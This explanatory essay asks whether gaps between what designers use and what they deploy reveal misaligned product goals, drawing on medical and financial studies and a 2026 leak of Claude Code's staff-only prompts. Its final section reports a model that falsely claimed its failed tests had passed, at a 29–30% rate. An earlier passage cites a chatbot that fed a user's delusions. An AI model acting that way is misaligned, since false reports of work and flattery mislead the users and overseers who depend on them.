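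Researchers disagree about whether people take more or less risk for others than for themselves when they could lose money. Andersson and colleagues, in *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion*, ran a large experiment with real payments and a random sample of Danes. Participants made the same choices for themselves and for others when they could only gain, but took more risk for others when losses were possible. Andersson and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain, and attribute it to weaker emotions when the money is someone else's. A meta-analysis quoted in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021) also found a difference only when losses were possible, but there people were more cautious for others (*d* = 0.33).

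Professionals may be less likely to recommend an option than to choose it for themselves, while the public may be more likely to recommend it. In *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment*, a survey about skin cancer, doctors and healthy people considered an intensive drug treatment with a 1% chance of helping. Among the doctors, 7% would accept it for themselves and 3% would recommend it to a patient. Among the healthy people, 10% would accept it and 21% would recommend it.

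Most of these experiments used students or members of the public, who seldom make decisions for others at work. Mayiwar therefore tested 1,337 Norwegian employees and managers in four experiments, having registered the hypotheses and methods in advance. In the first, 271 financial advisers chose between a safe and a risky pension investment, either for themselves or for a client. On a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the safe option) to 9 (strongly prefer the risky one), they averaged 3.45 for themselves and 3.19 for clients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other three experiments, about redundancies and pay negotiations, found almost no difference.

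The advisers did choose the risky investment less often for clients than for themselves when Mayiwar analysed their answers as a binary choice. The experiment was too small to reliably detect effects below a *d* of about 0.36. Professionals are therefore unlikely to have gaps as large as those in the earlier high-stakes scenarios, but the experiment could have missed smaller ones.

Honest designers may choose different settings for themselves than for users, and the direction of an innocent difference may vary. If designers of a health product choose riskier settings for themselves than for users, that is roughly what we would expect from the medical experiments. If they choose safer settings for themselves, ordinary caution on behalf of others can't explain the difference, so an auditor has more reason to investigate.

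### Swedish doctors and their medicines

While the experiments measure what people say or what they do with small sums, Swedish records cover years of actual medical treatment. Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *A Taste of Their Own Medicine*, used these records to study whether patients followed 63 official guidelines on prescription drugs. One guideline recommends that people take statins 12 to 18 months after a heart attack, and others advise pregnant women against certain antidepressants. For each guideline, the researchers identified everyone it applied to and checked their pharmacy purchases.

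Finkelstein and colleagues compared people with "access to expertise", meaning doctors and their partners, parents and children, with everyone else. The sample included 5.9 million people, about 149,000 of whom had such access at some point. After adjusting for age, income, education and other characteristics, they estimated that people with access followed the guidelines 50.6% of the time and people without access 54.4%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance or confusing instructions were the main reasons patients ignore guidelines. The gap of 3.8 percentage points is an average across the guidelines, weighted by how many people each one covers.

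The gap was wider for people closer to medical expertise. It was 8.4 points among doctors themselves, but 1.6 points when Finkelstein and colleagues counted people with a doctor anywhere in the extended family. The gap also varied by guideline. Doctors' families did worse on 41 of the 63, but chance could explain about half of those differences, and they did significantly better on three.

Wealth does not seem to explain the difference. Richer Swedes generally follow the guidelines more closely, but people related to doctors follow them much less than their incomes would predict. Health is harder to rule out, but adjusting for five major conditions barely changed the result. Greater comfort with taking drugs does not seem to explain the difference either. Doctors' families do use more prescription drugs than others, but being comfortable with drugs should make them more likely to follow guidelines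 that recommend a drug and less likely to follow guidelines that warn against one. They were less likely to follow both kinds, by 2.9 points for the first and 3.4 points for the second.

### Do experts know better or behave worse?

Finkelstein and colleagues next considered whether doctors know when to ignore a guideline. Guidelines are rules of thumb, and a doctor may have good reason to think one doesn't suit a particular patient. If that explains the gap, the gap should be wider where the evidence behind the guideline is weaker.

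Superior knowledge probably explains some of the gap but not most of it, unless even well-supported guidelines often fail to suit individual patients. In pregnancy, the gap was 2.3 points for drugs that women should take only when clearly needed and 1.2 points for drugs they should not take at all. For the other guidelines, Finkelstein and colleagues used evidence ratings from UpToDate, an American reference service for doctors. The gap was 3.7 points where the evidence was weaker and 3.4 points where it had the highest rating, a difference that could be due to chance. If doctors' families were only rejecting poorly supported advice, the gap should have nearly disappeared for the best-supported guidelines.

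The widest gap, 5.2 points, was for antibiotics. Swedish guidelines recommend starting with a drug that targets a narrow range of bacteria, such as penicillin V for a child's chest infection. This protects the public, because heavy use of broader drugs encourages resistant bacteria. An individual patient may do as well or better with the broader drug, and doctors' families seem to be more willing or more able to get it. The experts' own choice could therefore be better for them and still be a bad model for everyone else. An AI company could have a gap for similar reasons if it let its own chemists use a model without the safeguards that stop the public version from explaining how to make poisons.

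Finkelstein and colleagues measured only whether people followed the guidelines, so their Swedish study can't show whether departing from them helped or harmed the doctors' families. The Californian research on childbirth, by contrast, could compare complications as well as treatments. Other Swedish research has found that people with a health professional in the family are healthier overall, but this could have nothing to do with ignoring guidelines. Several studies have found that patients do worse when their doctors depart from prescribing guidelines, which suggests that at least some experts are overconfident.

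This weakens the case for using designers' choices as a standard for users. Finkelstein and colleagues note that some economists treat informed people's behaviour as a benchmark for good decisions, but doubt that this is appropriate for medicines. An auditor who began with the Swedish gap might conclude that official guidelines were serving somebody other than patients, but the gap could equally arise because doctors take too many liberties with their own prescriptions.

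### Military doctors as patients

Harmful or wasteful treatment can also occur without a gap. Frakes, Gruber and Jena (2021), in *Is Great Information Good Enough?*, used ten years of insurance claims from the US military's health system to compare the care that doctors and other military personnel received as patients. According to Finkelstein and colleagues' summary, doctors received only slightly more of the care that evidence supports and only slightly less of the care that it doesn't.

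The Canadian medical journal CMAJ reported in 2019 that 35% of the doctors had diagnostic tests before low-risk surgery, the same share as other patients. Patients gain little from such tests, which include chest X-rays before eye operations. Doctors were also no more likely to follow guidelines for diabetes or to take statins for heart disease. They were only modestly better at taking their medicines after a new diagnosis of high blood pressure or high cholesterol.

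An auditor who looked only for a gap between doctors and other patients in pre-operative testing would find nothing wrong, even though about a third of all these patients were having tests of little value. Jena told CMAJ that doctors have the same difficulties as other patients, and that giving people information is only one step towards good care. David Blackburn, who studies why patients don't take their medicines, was not surprised, and said that doctors, like anyone else, bring their own attitudes and biases to treatment.

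The proposed audit assumes that designers act on what they know. But an engineer who thinks a chatbot's daily reminder is bad for people may never get round to turning it off, and the audit would count them the same as an engineer who likes it. The gap is then small because people tend to leave settings alone, and it reveals very little about what the team thinks of the reminder.

### Financial advisers who take their own advice

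Military doctors at least had access to sound medical evidence, whether or not they used it. Some professionals give costly advice because they believe it. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) compared the personal investments of Canadian financial advisers with those of their clients. Critics of the industry often blame the high cost of advice on commissions, which reward advisers for selling expensive funds and trading often. If commissions were the whole problem, advisers should have chosen cheaper investments for themselves.

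Most advisers invested their own money much as they told their clients to. They traded frequently, bought funds that had recently done well, preferred expensive, actively managed funds, and diversified too little. After fees, advisers' returns were about 3 percentage points a year below those of comparable market investments, and clients' returns were similar. At that rate, an investor would be about 26% worse off after ten years.

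If anything, the advisers did slightly worse than their clients. CXO Advisory's *Ask for Advisor's Personal Investing Performance?* summarises a 2017 draft of the paper, which covered 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients at two large firms between 1999 and 2013. Before fees, advisers had an alpha (the return above or below what a portfolio's market exposure would predict) of −0.68% a year, compared with 0.14% for clients.

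Advisers might hold expensive funds just so they can tell clients they own the same ones. Linnainmaa and colleagues tested this by following advisers who left the industry and no longer had clients to persuade, and found that they kept investing in the same way. Inertia might explain keeping an old fund, but it is a poor explanation for frequent trading or chasing recent returns. The advisers' slightly worse results also count against the idea that this was a sales tactic, because someone who only wanted to impress clients could have copied the clients' portfolios exactly. Most likely, the advisers believed in what they sold.

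Commissions still did some harm. *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), an earlier version of the research, reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests. It also concluded that differences in advisers' beliefs accounted for most of the variation in what they earned from clients. A comparison of whole portfolios can therefore miss a minority of self-interested trades. Similarly, an auditor who averaged over all of a chatbot's settings could miss a single exploitative one if the designers' other settings matched the users'.

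Linnainmaa and colleagues' findings also imply that banning commissions would not stop all bad advice. A ban would remove the motive for the self-interested trades, but an adviser who sincerely prefers expensive funds would go on recommending them.

### Sincere error as a missed detection

A missed detection occurs when an audit finds nothing although the product is harming people. Some simple algebra shows why sincere error has this effect. Let *b* be what a product is really worth to the person who has it, and *e* the adviser's error in judging that value. Let *π* be what the adviser earns when a client takes the product. If the adviser cares as much about a dollar for the client as about a dollar of commission, then the adviser:

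- takes the product personally if *b* + *e* > 0
- recommends it if *b* + *e* + *π* > 0

The error appears in both conditions, so it can't cause a difference between them. Only *π* can. Suppose an invented fund costs whoever holds it $3 a year for every $100 invested, compared with a cheap alternative, so that *b* = −3. Three advisers might treat it like this:

| Adviser | What the adviser thinks the fund is worth to its holder | Commission | Buys it? | Recommends it? |
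|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken, no commission | +$1 | $0 | Yes | Yes |
| Well informed, with commission | −$3 | $4 | No | Yes |
| Mistaken, with commission | +$1 | $4 | Yes | Yes |

The client loses $3 with each of them, but only the well-informed adviser shows a gap. The mistaken adviser who earns a commission has a conflict of interest, but comparing portfolios would not reveal it because the adviser would have recommended the fund anyway. Many of the Canadian advisers were probably in this position. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that advisers have no conflict, and even weaker evidence that their advice is good.

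Conflicts of interest may also help mistaken beliefs persist. A firm that makes money from expensive funds has little reason to correct advisers who believe in them, and may find that believers make better salespeople. The firm's incentives would then shape the advice even though every adviser was sincere. At an AI company, people who think the product is good for users are more likely to apply for jobs and to stay. If return visits rise after the daily reminder launches, they may take this as proof that users value it, and so leave it on at home. The reminder could then spoil the evenings of engineers and users alike, with no gap between what the engineers choose for themselves and what they deploy.

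In the cases without a gap, researchers found the harm by using a standard from outside the profession. Linnainmaa and colleagues could compare advisers' portfolios with the market, and Frakes and colleagues could rely on medical evidence about which tests are useful. An auditor would need a similar outside standard to find out whether a reminder is good for people. For example, the auditor could turn the reminder off for a random group of users and ask them several months later whether they want it back.

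## What a difference can show about a company's objective

Designers can differ from users for innocent reasons, and a harmful product may leave no difference to find. How much an auditor can conclude from a gap depends on the argument that leads from the gap to the company's objective:

1. Designers know the product better than its users do.
2. When designers choose for themselves, they pursue their own welfare.
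3. The product affects designers much as it affects users.
4. A company that served its users would therefore deploy roughly what its designers choose for themselves.
5. The company deploys something different.
6. The product therefore serves something other than its users' welfare.

App makers have an informal version of this argument. Nir and Far's *The Morality of Manipulation*, a blog post about habit-forming products, asks makers whether they would use the product themselves and whether they believe it will materially improve users' lives. The answers give four types of maker:

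| | Believes it improves users' lives | Does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Would use it | Facilitator | Entertainer |
| Would not use it | Peddler | Dealer |

Presumably, only the dealer is motivated by money. The peddler may have built a fitness app because they sincerely wanted to help, but never use it themselves. An auditor who looked only at whether the makers used their own products would see the same gap in both cases, and would have to find out what the makers believed to tell them apart.

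### Objections to the premises

Designers know how a product works, but they may not know what it does to people, and expertise is often narrow. Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2014), in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, matched American households' shopping records to surveys of what they knew. People who could name the active ingredients in headache pills were more likely to buy the shop's own brand of pill, but no more likely to buy its own brand of salt or sugar. Similarly, an engineer who coded a chatbot's daily reminder may have no special knowledge of loneliness. Some staff do have an advantage over users, however. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, points out that people who read their own conversations one exchange at a time can hardly notice a drift over several months, while the developer can see it in data from many users.

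Even well-informed people don't always do what is good for them. In *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019) estimated that American households would buy 31% to 37% fewer sugary drinks if they had both a dietitian's knowledge of nutrition and perfect self-control. AI designers know their product well but may still lack self-control. With habit-forming features such as reminders, weak self-control tends to hide a gap between what designers would prefer for themselves and what they deploy, because designers who can't resist a feature will leave it on like everyone else. If they turn it off, weak self-control is an unlikely explanation, although some people give up entirely what others can enjoy in moderation.

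Staff may also use AI to get a good performance review. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* that Meta told its engineers in September 2026 that it would not judge their work by how many tokens (the units of text that AI models process) they used. Running up one's AI use to look good in internal statistics had become common enough to have a name, "tokenmaxxing". Meta says it has always assessed staff on their contributions, but some employees disagree. If they are right, earlier figures for staff use partly reflect attempts to get better reviews.

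The premise that a product affects designers and users alike is doubtful, because the same product can affect even one person differently at different times of day. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes someone who wants calm music while working. Songs by a favourite singer would keep this person listening for longer but distract them from the work, though in the evening they might want only those songs. An engineer who has tested a chatbot all day and a widower who has spoken to nobody since breakfast are likely to differ more than this listener does between work and evening. The premise is safer when the auditor compares people in similar circumstances, or studies effects that depend little on circumstances, such as the danger of a wrong drug dose.

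The fourth premise is the weakest, because designers who deploy what they would choose for themselves may only be imposing their own tastes. In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020), participants decided which payments a stranger could choose between. One option paid nothing that day and 15 units of money six months later, while an impatient alternative paid 4 that day and 2 six months later. Participants could have just advised against the impatient option, but 31% removed it. They generally believed such restrictions helped. Those who were more patient with their own money imposed more patience on others, and participants wrongly assumed strangers' choices would resemble their own.

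A company also has to set one default for many different people. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2023) shows that the best restriction depends on how preferences vary across the population and how often people with each preference choose badly. Suppose seven in ten users benefit from the reminder and three in ten are slightly annoyed by it. If every engineer is in the annoyed minority, the gap between the engineers' own settings and the default will be large, yet "on" may still be the right default.

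So the fourth premise must instead be that a company that served its users would deploy roughly what those users would choose if they knew what its designers know. Designers' own choices then matter only as a stand-in for what informed users would want.

The fifth premise is harder to establish than it looks, because staff behaviour may not reflect a free choice. In an internal memo described in Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025), Amazon suggested that its engineers use the company's own programming tool and ruled out support for additional tools from other firms. Amazon later announced that staff could use Anthropic's Claude Code and, a week afterwards, OpenAI's Codex, according to Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*. An auditor might have found a small gap between what staff used and what Amazon sold before the change and a larger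 one after it, even if no engineer's opinion of any tool had changed.

### What the product might serve instead

Even if all five premises hold, the company might not be putting profit before its users. The product might be protecting other people, and Gabriel and colleagues distinguish assistants that favour society at the user's expense from those that favour the developer. The company may also have chosen a bad metric without meaning any harm, which Lerman (2026) calls "functional misalignment" in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*.

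*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. Each of these gets a score, and the total value is the sum of the four scores. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. The best possible result is 5 on each, for a total of 20.

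Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the metric. If the system maximises the sum of those two scores, each rises to about 7.1 and the other two fall to 0. The metric rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total value falls from 20 to 14.1. Chatbot training may have a similar flaw. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for well-being, argues that asking people to choose the better of two answers within a single session rewards agreement and reassurance, even when contradicting the user would help them more in the long run.

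A bad outcome doesn't show that anyone wanted it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) notes, in discussing revealed preference, that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail. The same caution applies to companies, and the next step is to establish whether the company knew about the outcome.

Lange makes this distinction by applying the ethics of fiduciaries to developers. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who has agreed to act in another person's interests. Satisfaction ratings measure users' interests imperfectly, and relying on them is at first only a failure of competence. It becomes disloyalty if the company knows the ratings are misleading and keeps using them uncorrected because a correction would reduce engagement. Metrics tied to retention or revenue create a conflict of interest from the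 start. For Lange, acting under such a conflict is wrong even if no harm results, just as a trustee does wrong by investing the trust's money in a venture the trustee also profits from, even if the venture succeeds.

A self-other gap can be evidence of what a company knew. If the engineers who ran the experiments on the reminder have all turned it off, the company can't easily claim that nobody had doubts. The auditor would still need to find out whether the engineers told the people who set the default, and what happened if they did.

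### Five parts of a gap

To find out how much of a gap comes from the company's incentives, an auditor can change one thing at a time about who decides and for whom. The table does this for the reminder, using invented figures:

| Who decides, and for whom | Share with the reminder on | Change in points | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, for themselves | 30% | | |
| The same engineers, if they had no duty to test the feature | 25% | −5 | Constraints |
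| Outsiders who know what the engineers know, for themselves | 40% | +15 | Taste and circumstance |
| The same outsiders without that knowledge | 60% | +20 | Information |
| Someone equally uninformed who earns nothing from return visits, for the outsiders | 70% | +10 | Psychology of deciding for others |
| The company, for the outsiders | 95% | +25 | Incentive |

The changes add up to the full 65 points, but only the last 25 points directly indicate a misaligned objective. An auditor could observe the first and last rows but would have to estimate the others from experiments or comparison groups. The size of each change can also depend on the order of the steps. For example, if the engineers' knowledge matters only to people who already dislike notifications, information will seem more important among engineers than among outsiders.

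Constraints such as price, access and company rules can create a gap between what designers use and what they deploy, or hide one. An engineer may use the most expensive model because the employer pays for it, and testers may have to leave on features that they dislike.

Bronnenberg and colleagues show how to separate the effect of information from the effects of taste, circumstance and constraints. A hundred Bayer aspirin cost $6.29 at the pharmacy chain CVS, while CVS's own brand, with the same dose and active ingredient, cost $1.99. Pharmacists bought national brands of headache remedy 9% of the time, compared with 26% for the average consumer. To allow for differences in income and status, the researchers compared similar occupations, such as doctors and lawyers. They also compared people who shopped at the same chain in the same area and quarter, and looked at experts who no longer worked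 in their field and so were less likely to get free samples or staff discounts. After adjustment, households whose main shopper was a pharmacist or doctor were still 15 percentage points more likely than other households to choose the shop's own brand.

The pharmacists and the other shoppers were all buying for themselves, so an adviser's incentive could not have produced this gap directly. But the method assumes that no remaining differences in taste between experts and other people affect the choice. Allcott and colleagues call a similar assumption the key weakness of their own estimates.

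In the reminder example, a difference in information is an innocent explanation only if whoever set the default didn't know what the engineers knew. If the product manager had seen the same experimental results, the company can't attribute those 20 points to its own ignorance. The auditor would then have to ask whether incentives explain them.

Deciding for others can widen or narrow a gap. Grossmann (2024), in *Knowledge and Freedom*, ran experiments in which participants could let a stranger choose between a safe payment and a lottery, or impose one of them. The model behind the experiments gives an option *z* the value:

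*W*(*z*) = *φU*(*z*) + (1 − *φ*)*V*(*z*)

Here *U* is the participant's own preference, *V* is the stranger's, and *φ* is the weight the participant puts on their own. When participants knew what the stranger preferred, the results were consistent with them giving both preferences similar weight (*φ* of about one half). Designers who behave like this will shift a product towards their own tastes, which narrows the gap between what they choose for themselves and what they deploy to users.

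Caution has the opposite effect. When a participant and the stranger both preferred the safe payment, the participant imposed it in 79.6% of cases, but when both preferred the lottery, the participant imposed it in only 52.2%. Participants' earnings didn't depend on the stranger's choice, so this looks like the innocent caution found in the medical experiments.

### Withheld information as a separate fault

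Suppose the gap exists only because the engineers know something users don't, and users who knew it would turn the reminder off too. The company may have set the default in good faith, but it still has to explain why it didn't tell users. Lange treats this failure to tell them as a breach of candour, the duty to disclose the facts people need to protect their own interests. It is a different fault from disloyalty and has a different remedy, which is for the company to publish what it knows, whether or not it also changes the default.

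A company can have a reason to keep quiet even if it never says anything false. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that if all shoppers were as well informed as pharmacists and doctors, and prices stayed the same, national brands of headache remedy would lose half their variable profits. The manufacturers would benefit from shoppers' ignorance even if they had done nothing to cause it.

Grossmann calls withholding information from people "paternalism by omission" when the reason is that their mistakes will probably lead them to the option the person withholding it prefers. Participants who withheld information tended to expect mistakes in that direction. Only about 3.3% of participants deliberately withheld information to justify intervening, but participants had no money at stake.

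A company can withhold information from users even when its designers choose the same settings for themselves. Engineers who enjoy the reminder might leave it on at home while their company hides an experiment showing that it shortens users' sleep by half an hour. Comparing settings would not reveal this, so an auditor should separately check what the company has found out and what it has told its users.

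### How much a gap should change an auditor's mind

An auditor can use Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how much they can learn from a gap. The numbers here are invented, and no one appears to have measured the real ones for AI products. Suppose 20% of features work against users, and a gap appears for 60% of those features and 30% of harmless ones.

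The auditor then runs a second test, which is whether the gap vanishes where the company earns nothing from extra use. For instance, the company might sell the same chatbot to consumers, whose visits bring in advertising revenue, and to businesses that pay a fixed fee under a long contract. If the reminder is on by default only for consumers, the gap may vanish among business users. Suppose this happens for 70% of harmful features and 15% of harmless ones. For 1,000 features, the results would be:

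| Result | Harmful features | Harmless features | Probability that a feature is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| No gap | 80 | 560 | 12.5% |
| Gap | 120 | 240 | 33% |
| Gap that remains without the incentive | 36 | 204 | 15% |
| Gap that vanishes without the incentive | 84 | 36 | 70% |

A gap raises the probability that a feature works against users from 20% to 33%, which is enough for an audit signal. The absence of a gap lowers it only to 12.5%, and 80 harmful features go undetected. The second test is more informative because its result is nearly five times as common among harmful features as among harmless ones, while a gap is only twice as common. The final probability also depends heavily on the starting one. If only 5% of features worked against users, the same two results together would raise the probability to 33% instead of 70%.

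This calculation assumes that the tests are conditionally independent, meaning that among harmful features, and separately among harmless ones, finding a gap doesn't change the chance that the second test comes out positive. The assumption fails if both results have the same cause. For example, engineers and business customers may both turn off reminders because they work in offices and get too many messages. A harmless reminder would then produce a gap with consumers but none with business users. If the second test came out positive for 30% instead of 15% of the harmless features with a gap, the final probability would be 54%.

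Researchers who study AI agents can isolate the effect of incentives more cleanly. The benchmark *CAVEAT* (2026) sends agents to nine simulated online marketplaces with a user's shopping request, and compares their performance with and without features that steer them away from the user's best option. In its notation:

Δ = *R*(*E*₀) − *R*(*E*)

*R* measures how well the agent does, *E*₀ is the marketplace without the competing incentive, and *E* is the marketplace with it. The task stays the same, so a large Δ means the agent could have found the right product but the marketplace led it to a different one. An auditor of a real chatbot could seldom isolate the incentive this way, because consumers and business customers differ in more than how they pay.

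A company can also earn money from extra use that doesn't harm users. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* gives the example of a tutoring chatbot that charges for each call, where longer conversations benefit both the student and the company. Conversely, a harmful feature may be unprofitable. In the model in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, changes to a platform can steadily raise engagement until users abruptly quit. A company that made such changes by mistake might make them for every type of customer, and the second test would not detect them.

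### An expert's tool with limits for novices

Suppose hospital pharmacists build an assistant that calculates doses of dangerous drugs. They use the full version, while the public gets one that refuses to give doses and tells people to ask a pharmacist. The gap is 100 percentage points, but the third premise fails because the pharmacists can recognise a wrong answer and most users can't. The refusals also reduce how much people use the product, so a wish for more engagement wouldn't explain them.

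Safety could still be a pretext for charging more. An auditor could check whether the company lifts the limits for people who demonstrate the relevant knowledge or for anyone who pays. In Grossmann's experiments, participants intervened over 60% less often when the stranger was fully informed about the choice. A company concerned with safety should likewise relax its limits for qualified users. If a novice can remove the limits by buying the premium plan, the company probably set them to sell that plan.

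### A children's product

Adults who design a reading app for six-year-olds don't need it themselves, so an auditor would learn nothing from comparing their use with the children's. Nir and Far allows an exception for makers who would have used the product when they were younger, but warns that the odds of success fall the further they are from their former selves. A designer who grew up without chatbots has little relevant experience to remember.

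What designers choose for their own children is better evidence, but it changes the second premise, because the designers are deciding for someone else. Parents may be more cautious with a child than with themselves, and an engineer's child may have books and tutors that make the app less useful. An auditor should therefore compare the designers with other well-informed parents, such as teachers who have studied the app and have no stake in it. If those teachers let their children use it and the designers don't, taste and parental caution become less likely explanations, and the designers may know something the teachers don't.

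### A designer who enjoys what harms others

The argument is least useful when designers love a product that is bad for some of its users. Engineers at a chatbot company might enjoy long, speculative conversations late at night and still get up for work. *Position* recounts a widely reported case in which a similar conversation went on for days. The assistant kept reinforcing the user's sense of progress and urgency, while the user slept and ate less and lost touch with reality. Like the financial advisers who believed in what they sold, these engineers would choose the same product for themselves, so an auditor would find no gap between what they use and what they deploy. They may assume that other people respond to these conversations as they do, like the participants in Ambuehl and colleagues' experiment who expected strangers to share their preferences.

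Sources disagree about whether the designers have done anything wrong. Nir and Far holds that makers have met their moral obligation if they would use the product themselves and believe it improves lives, and that the small minority of users affected by extreme use are responsible for it. Lange, however, holds that a company whose users have come to rely on it over months has a duty to look for harm that accumulates too slowly for them to notice. On this view, a company that could detect such harm in its data but never looks is at fault, however much its designers enjoy the product.

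## The AI tools that company staff use and the versions the public gets

The chatbot's daily reminder is an invented example, but in March 2026 a packaging mistake at Anthropic let outsiders study a real gap between the staff and public versions of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Claude Code combines a Claude model with software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Companies normally compress this kind of software before release, so that customers can run it but can't easily read it. On 30 March, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 with a source map, a file from which anyone could reconstruct the original code. According to *Inside Claude Code*, an intern at a blockchain startup found the file and posted more than 512,000 lines of code. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed the leak and blamed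 human error in packaging the release, not a security breach.

### What staff received

Before a user types anything, Claude Code gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions. The exposed code contained one version of this prompt for Anthropic's employees and another for everyone else. The most detailed analysis is *Model-Specific Tuning and A/B Testing*, a chapter of an online book that quotes the code with line numbers. When Anthropic compiles Claude Code for the public, the compiler deletes the staff-only passages, so customers couldn't have switched them on or found them by taking the program apart.

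Four of the staff-only instructions corrected bad habits in a model codenamed Capybara v8. Anthropic's engineers left comments beside them for colleagues who would later decide whether to keep them:

| Instruction to the model | What the engineers' comment gives |
|---|---|
| Write few comments in the code | Remove or soften once the model stops over-commenting |
| Check that the work runs before calling it complete | Release to the public once an A/B test has validated it |
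| Tell users about their misconceptions and nearby bugs | Release to the public once an A/B test has validated it |
| Report failed tests honestly | The model's rate of false claims: 29–30%, against 16.7% for an earlier version |

At least two of the instructions were trials. Engineers wrote "un-gate once validated on external via A/B" beside both, where "un-gate" means to remove the staff-only condition. The comment on honest reporting contains no such plan. *Model-Specific Tuning and A/B Testing* lists a lower rate of false claims as the condition for lifting the restriction, but that is an inference from the figures.

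The honesty rule required the model to report when tests had failed or when it had not run them, and to state confirmed successes without needless disclaimers.

For larger jobs, such as changes to three or more files, the staff version also started a second AI agent to check the first one's work. The second agent could run the code but not edit it, and was told to try to break the result. If it found a failure, the first agent had to fix it and resubmit the work. The staff version also limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 words in its final answer, while the public version asked for brevity without giving a number.

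The staff and public builds differed by 100 percentage points on each of these instructions, which reflects Anthropic's decision about what its employees should have.

### What happened when the public got the word limits

On 16 April, Anthropic added limits of 25 and 100 words to the public version when it released Opus 4.7, a new model that tended to be wordy. The 100-word limit had an exception for tasks that needed more detail. Both numbers match the staff-only limits in the leaked code. Anthropic had tested the change internally for several weeks and found no loss of quality in its evaluations, according to its 23 April post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

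By then, users had been complaining about Claude Code for weeks. While investigating, Anthropic's engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limits on 20 April. The post-mortem traces the complaints to this change and two earlier ones:

| Change | Reached users | Reversed or fixed | Why Anthropic released it |
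|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Tests showed slightly lower intelligence but much faster answers |
| Bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Reviews, automated tests and staff use all missed the bug |
| Word limits | 16 April | 20 April | The first evaluations showed no loss of quality |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that a Reddit user found the system prompt still contained instructions to keep replies brief after the numerical limits were withdrawn. This doesn't contradict Anthropic, because the public prompt already contained instructions to be concise before the limits were added.

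### How a staff experiment helped hide a bug

Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's reasoning, so that the model can refer back to why it made each change. After a session had been idle for over an hour, the software was supposed to delete the older reasoning once, to make the session quicker and cheaper to resume. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. This left the model with hardly any record of why it had done anything, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

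Anthropic's staff use Claude Code every day and might have noticed the bug first, but a staff-only experiment on message queuing made it harder to reproduce. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public build. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Anthropic promised that a larger share of its staff would use "the exact public build of Claude Code", but gave no figure or deadline. If it keeps this promise, staff will notice more of the faults that users encounter. InfoQ blames the different builds for all three missed problems, which overstates their effect, because staff apparently tested the word limits for weeks without noticing the harm, and only a wider evaluation revealed it.

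Staff with the same build may also use it differently from customers. Anthropic described the reasoning bug as affecting only a "corner case", sessions left idle. Willison (2026) reported, in a note also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, having 11 such sessions open at the time, and estimated spending more time giving instructions in old sessions than in new ones.

The change in reasoning effort could have been better evidence for an auditor than the leaked prompts, because anyone could reverse it with a command. Most users stayed on medium even after Anthropic added notices and made the selector more visible, although complaints eventually convinced the company that people wanted a higher default. If most of Anthropic's engineers had switched back to high during those five weeks, the company would have had an early warning from people who understood the setting. The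 post-mortem does not include figures on which setting staff used.

### A better product for staff, or a trial on them?

The leak can be read as showing that Anthropic knew how to make Claude Code more honest about failed tests and kept the improvement for its own staff. Any programmer would want the model to check its work and admit failures. The engineers had measured the problem, and they left no written plan to release the honesty rule. The company may also have had a reason to ration the second agent, because it uses extra computing power. According to InfoQ, Anthropic told Fortune that "compute is a constraint across the entire industry".

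The other reading is that staff were the test group. The engineers' comments support this for the rules on checking work and speaking up. They are fairly good evidence because the engineers wrote them for colleagues and had no reason to expect the public to read them. The word limits also support this reading, since they followed the same path from staff to the public and turned out to make the product worse. A company keeping the best version for itself would hardly have given its own engineers those limits first. Anthropic's usual practice of giving employees new features before customers fits this too.

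The four instructions were corrections for Capybara v8, so it also matters whether the public was using that model. Nolan reports that Capybara was an internal name for an upcoming model more capable than Opus, while *Model-Specific Tuning and A/B Testing* treats it as a codename within the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 series, which was already public. Customers may have had little need for the corrections if only staff had Capybara v8. If customers had it too, they were using a model with a known false-claims rate of 29–30%, without the instruction Anthropic had written to reduce it.

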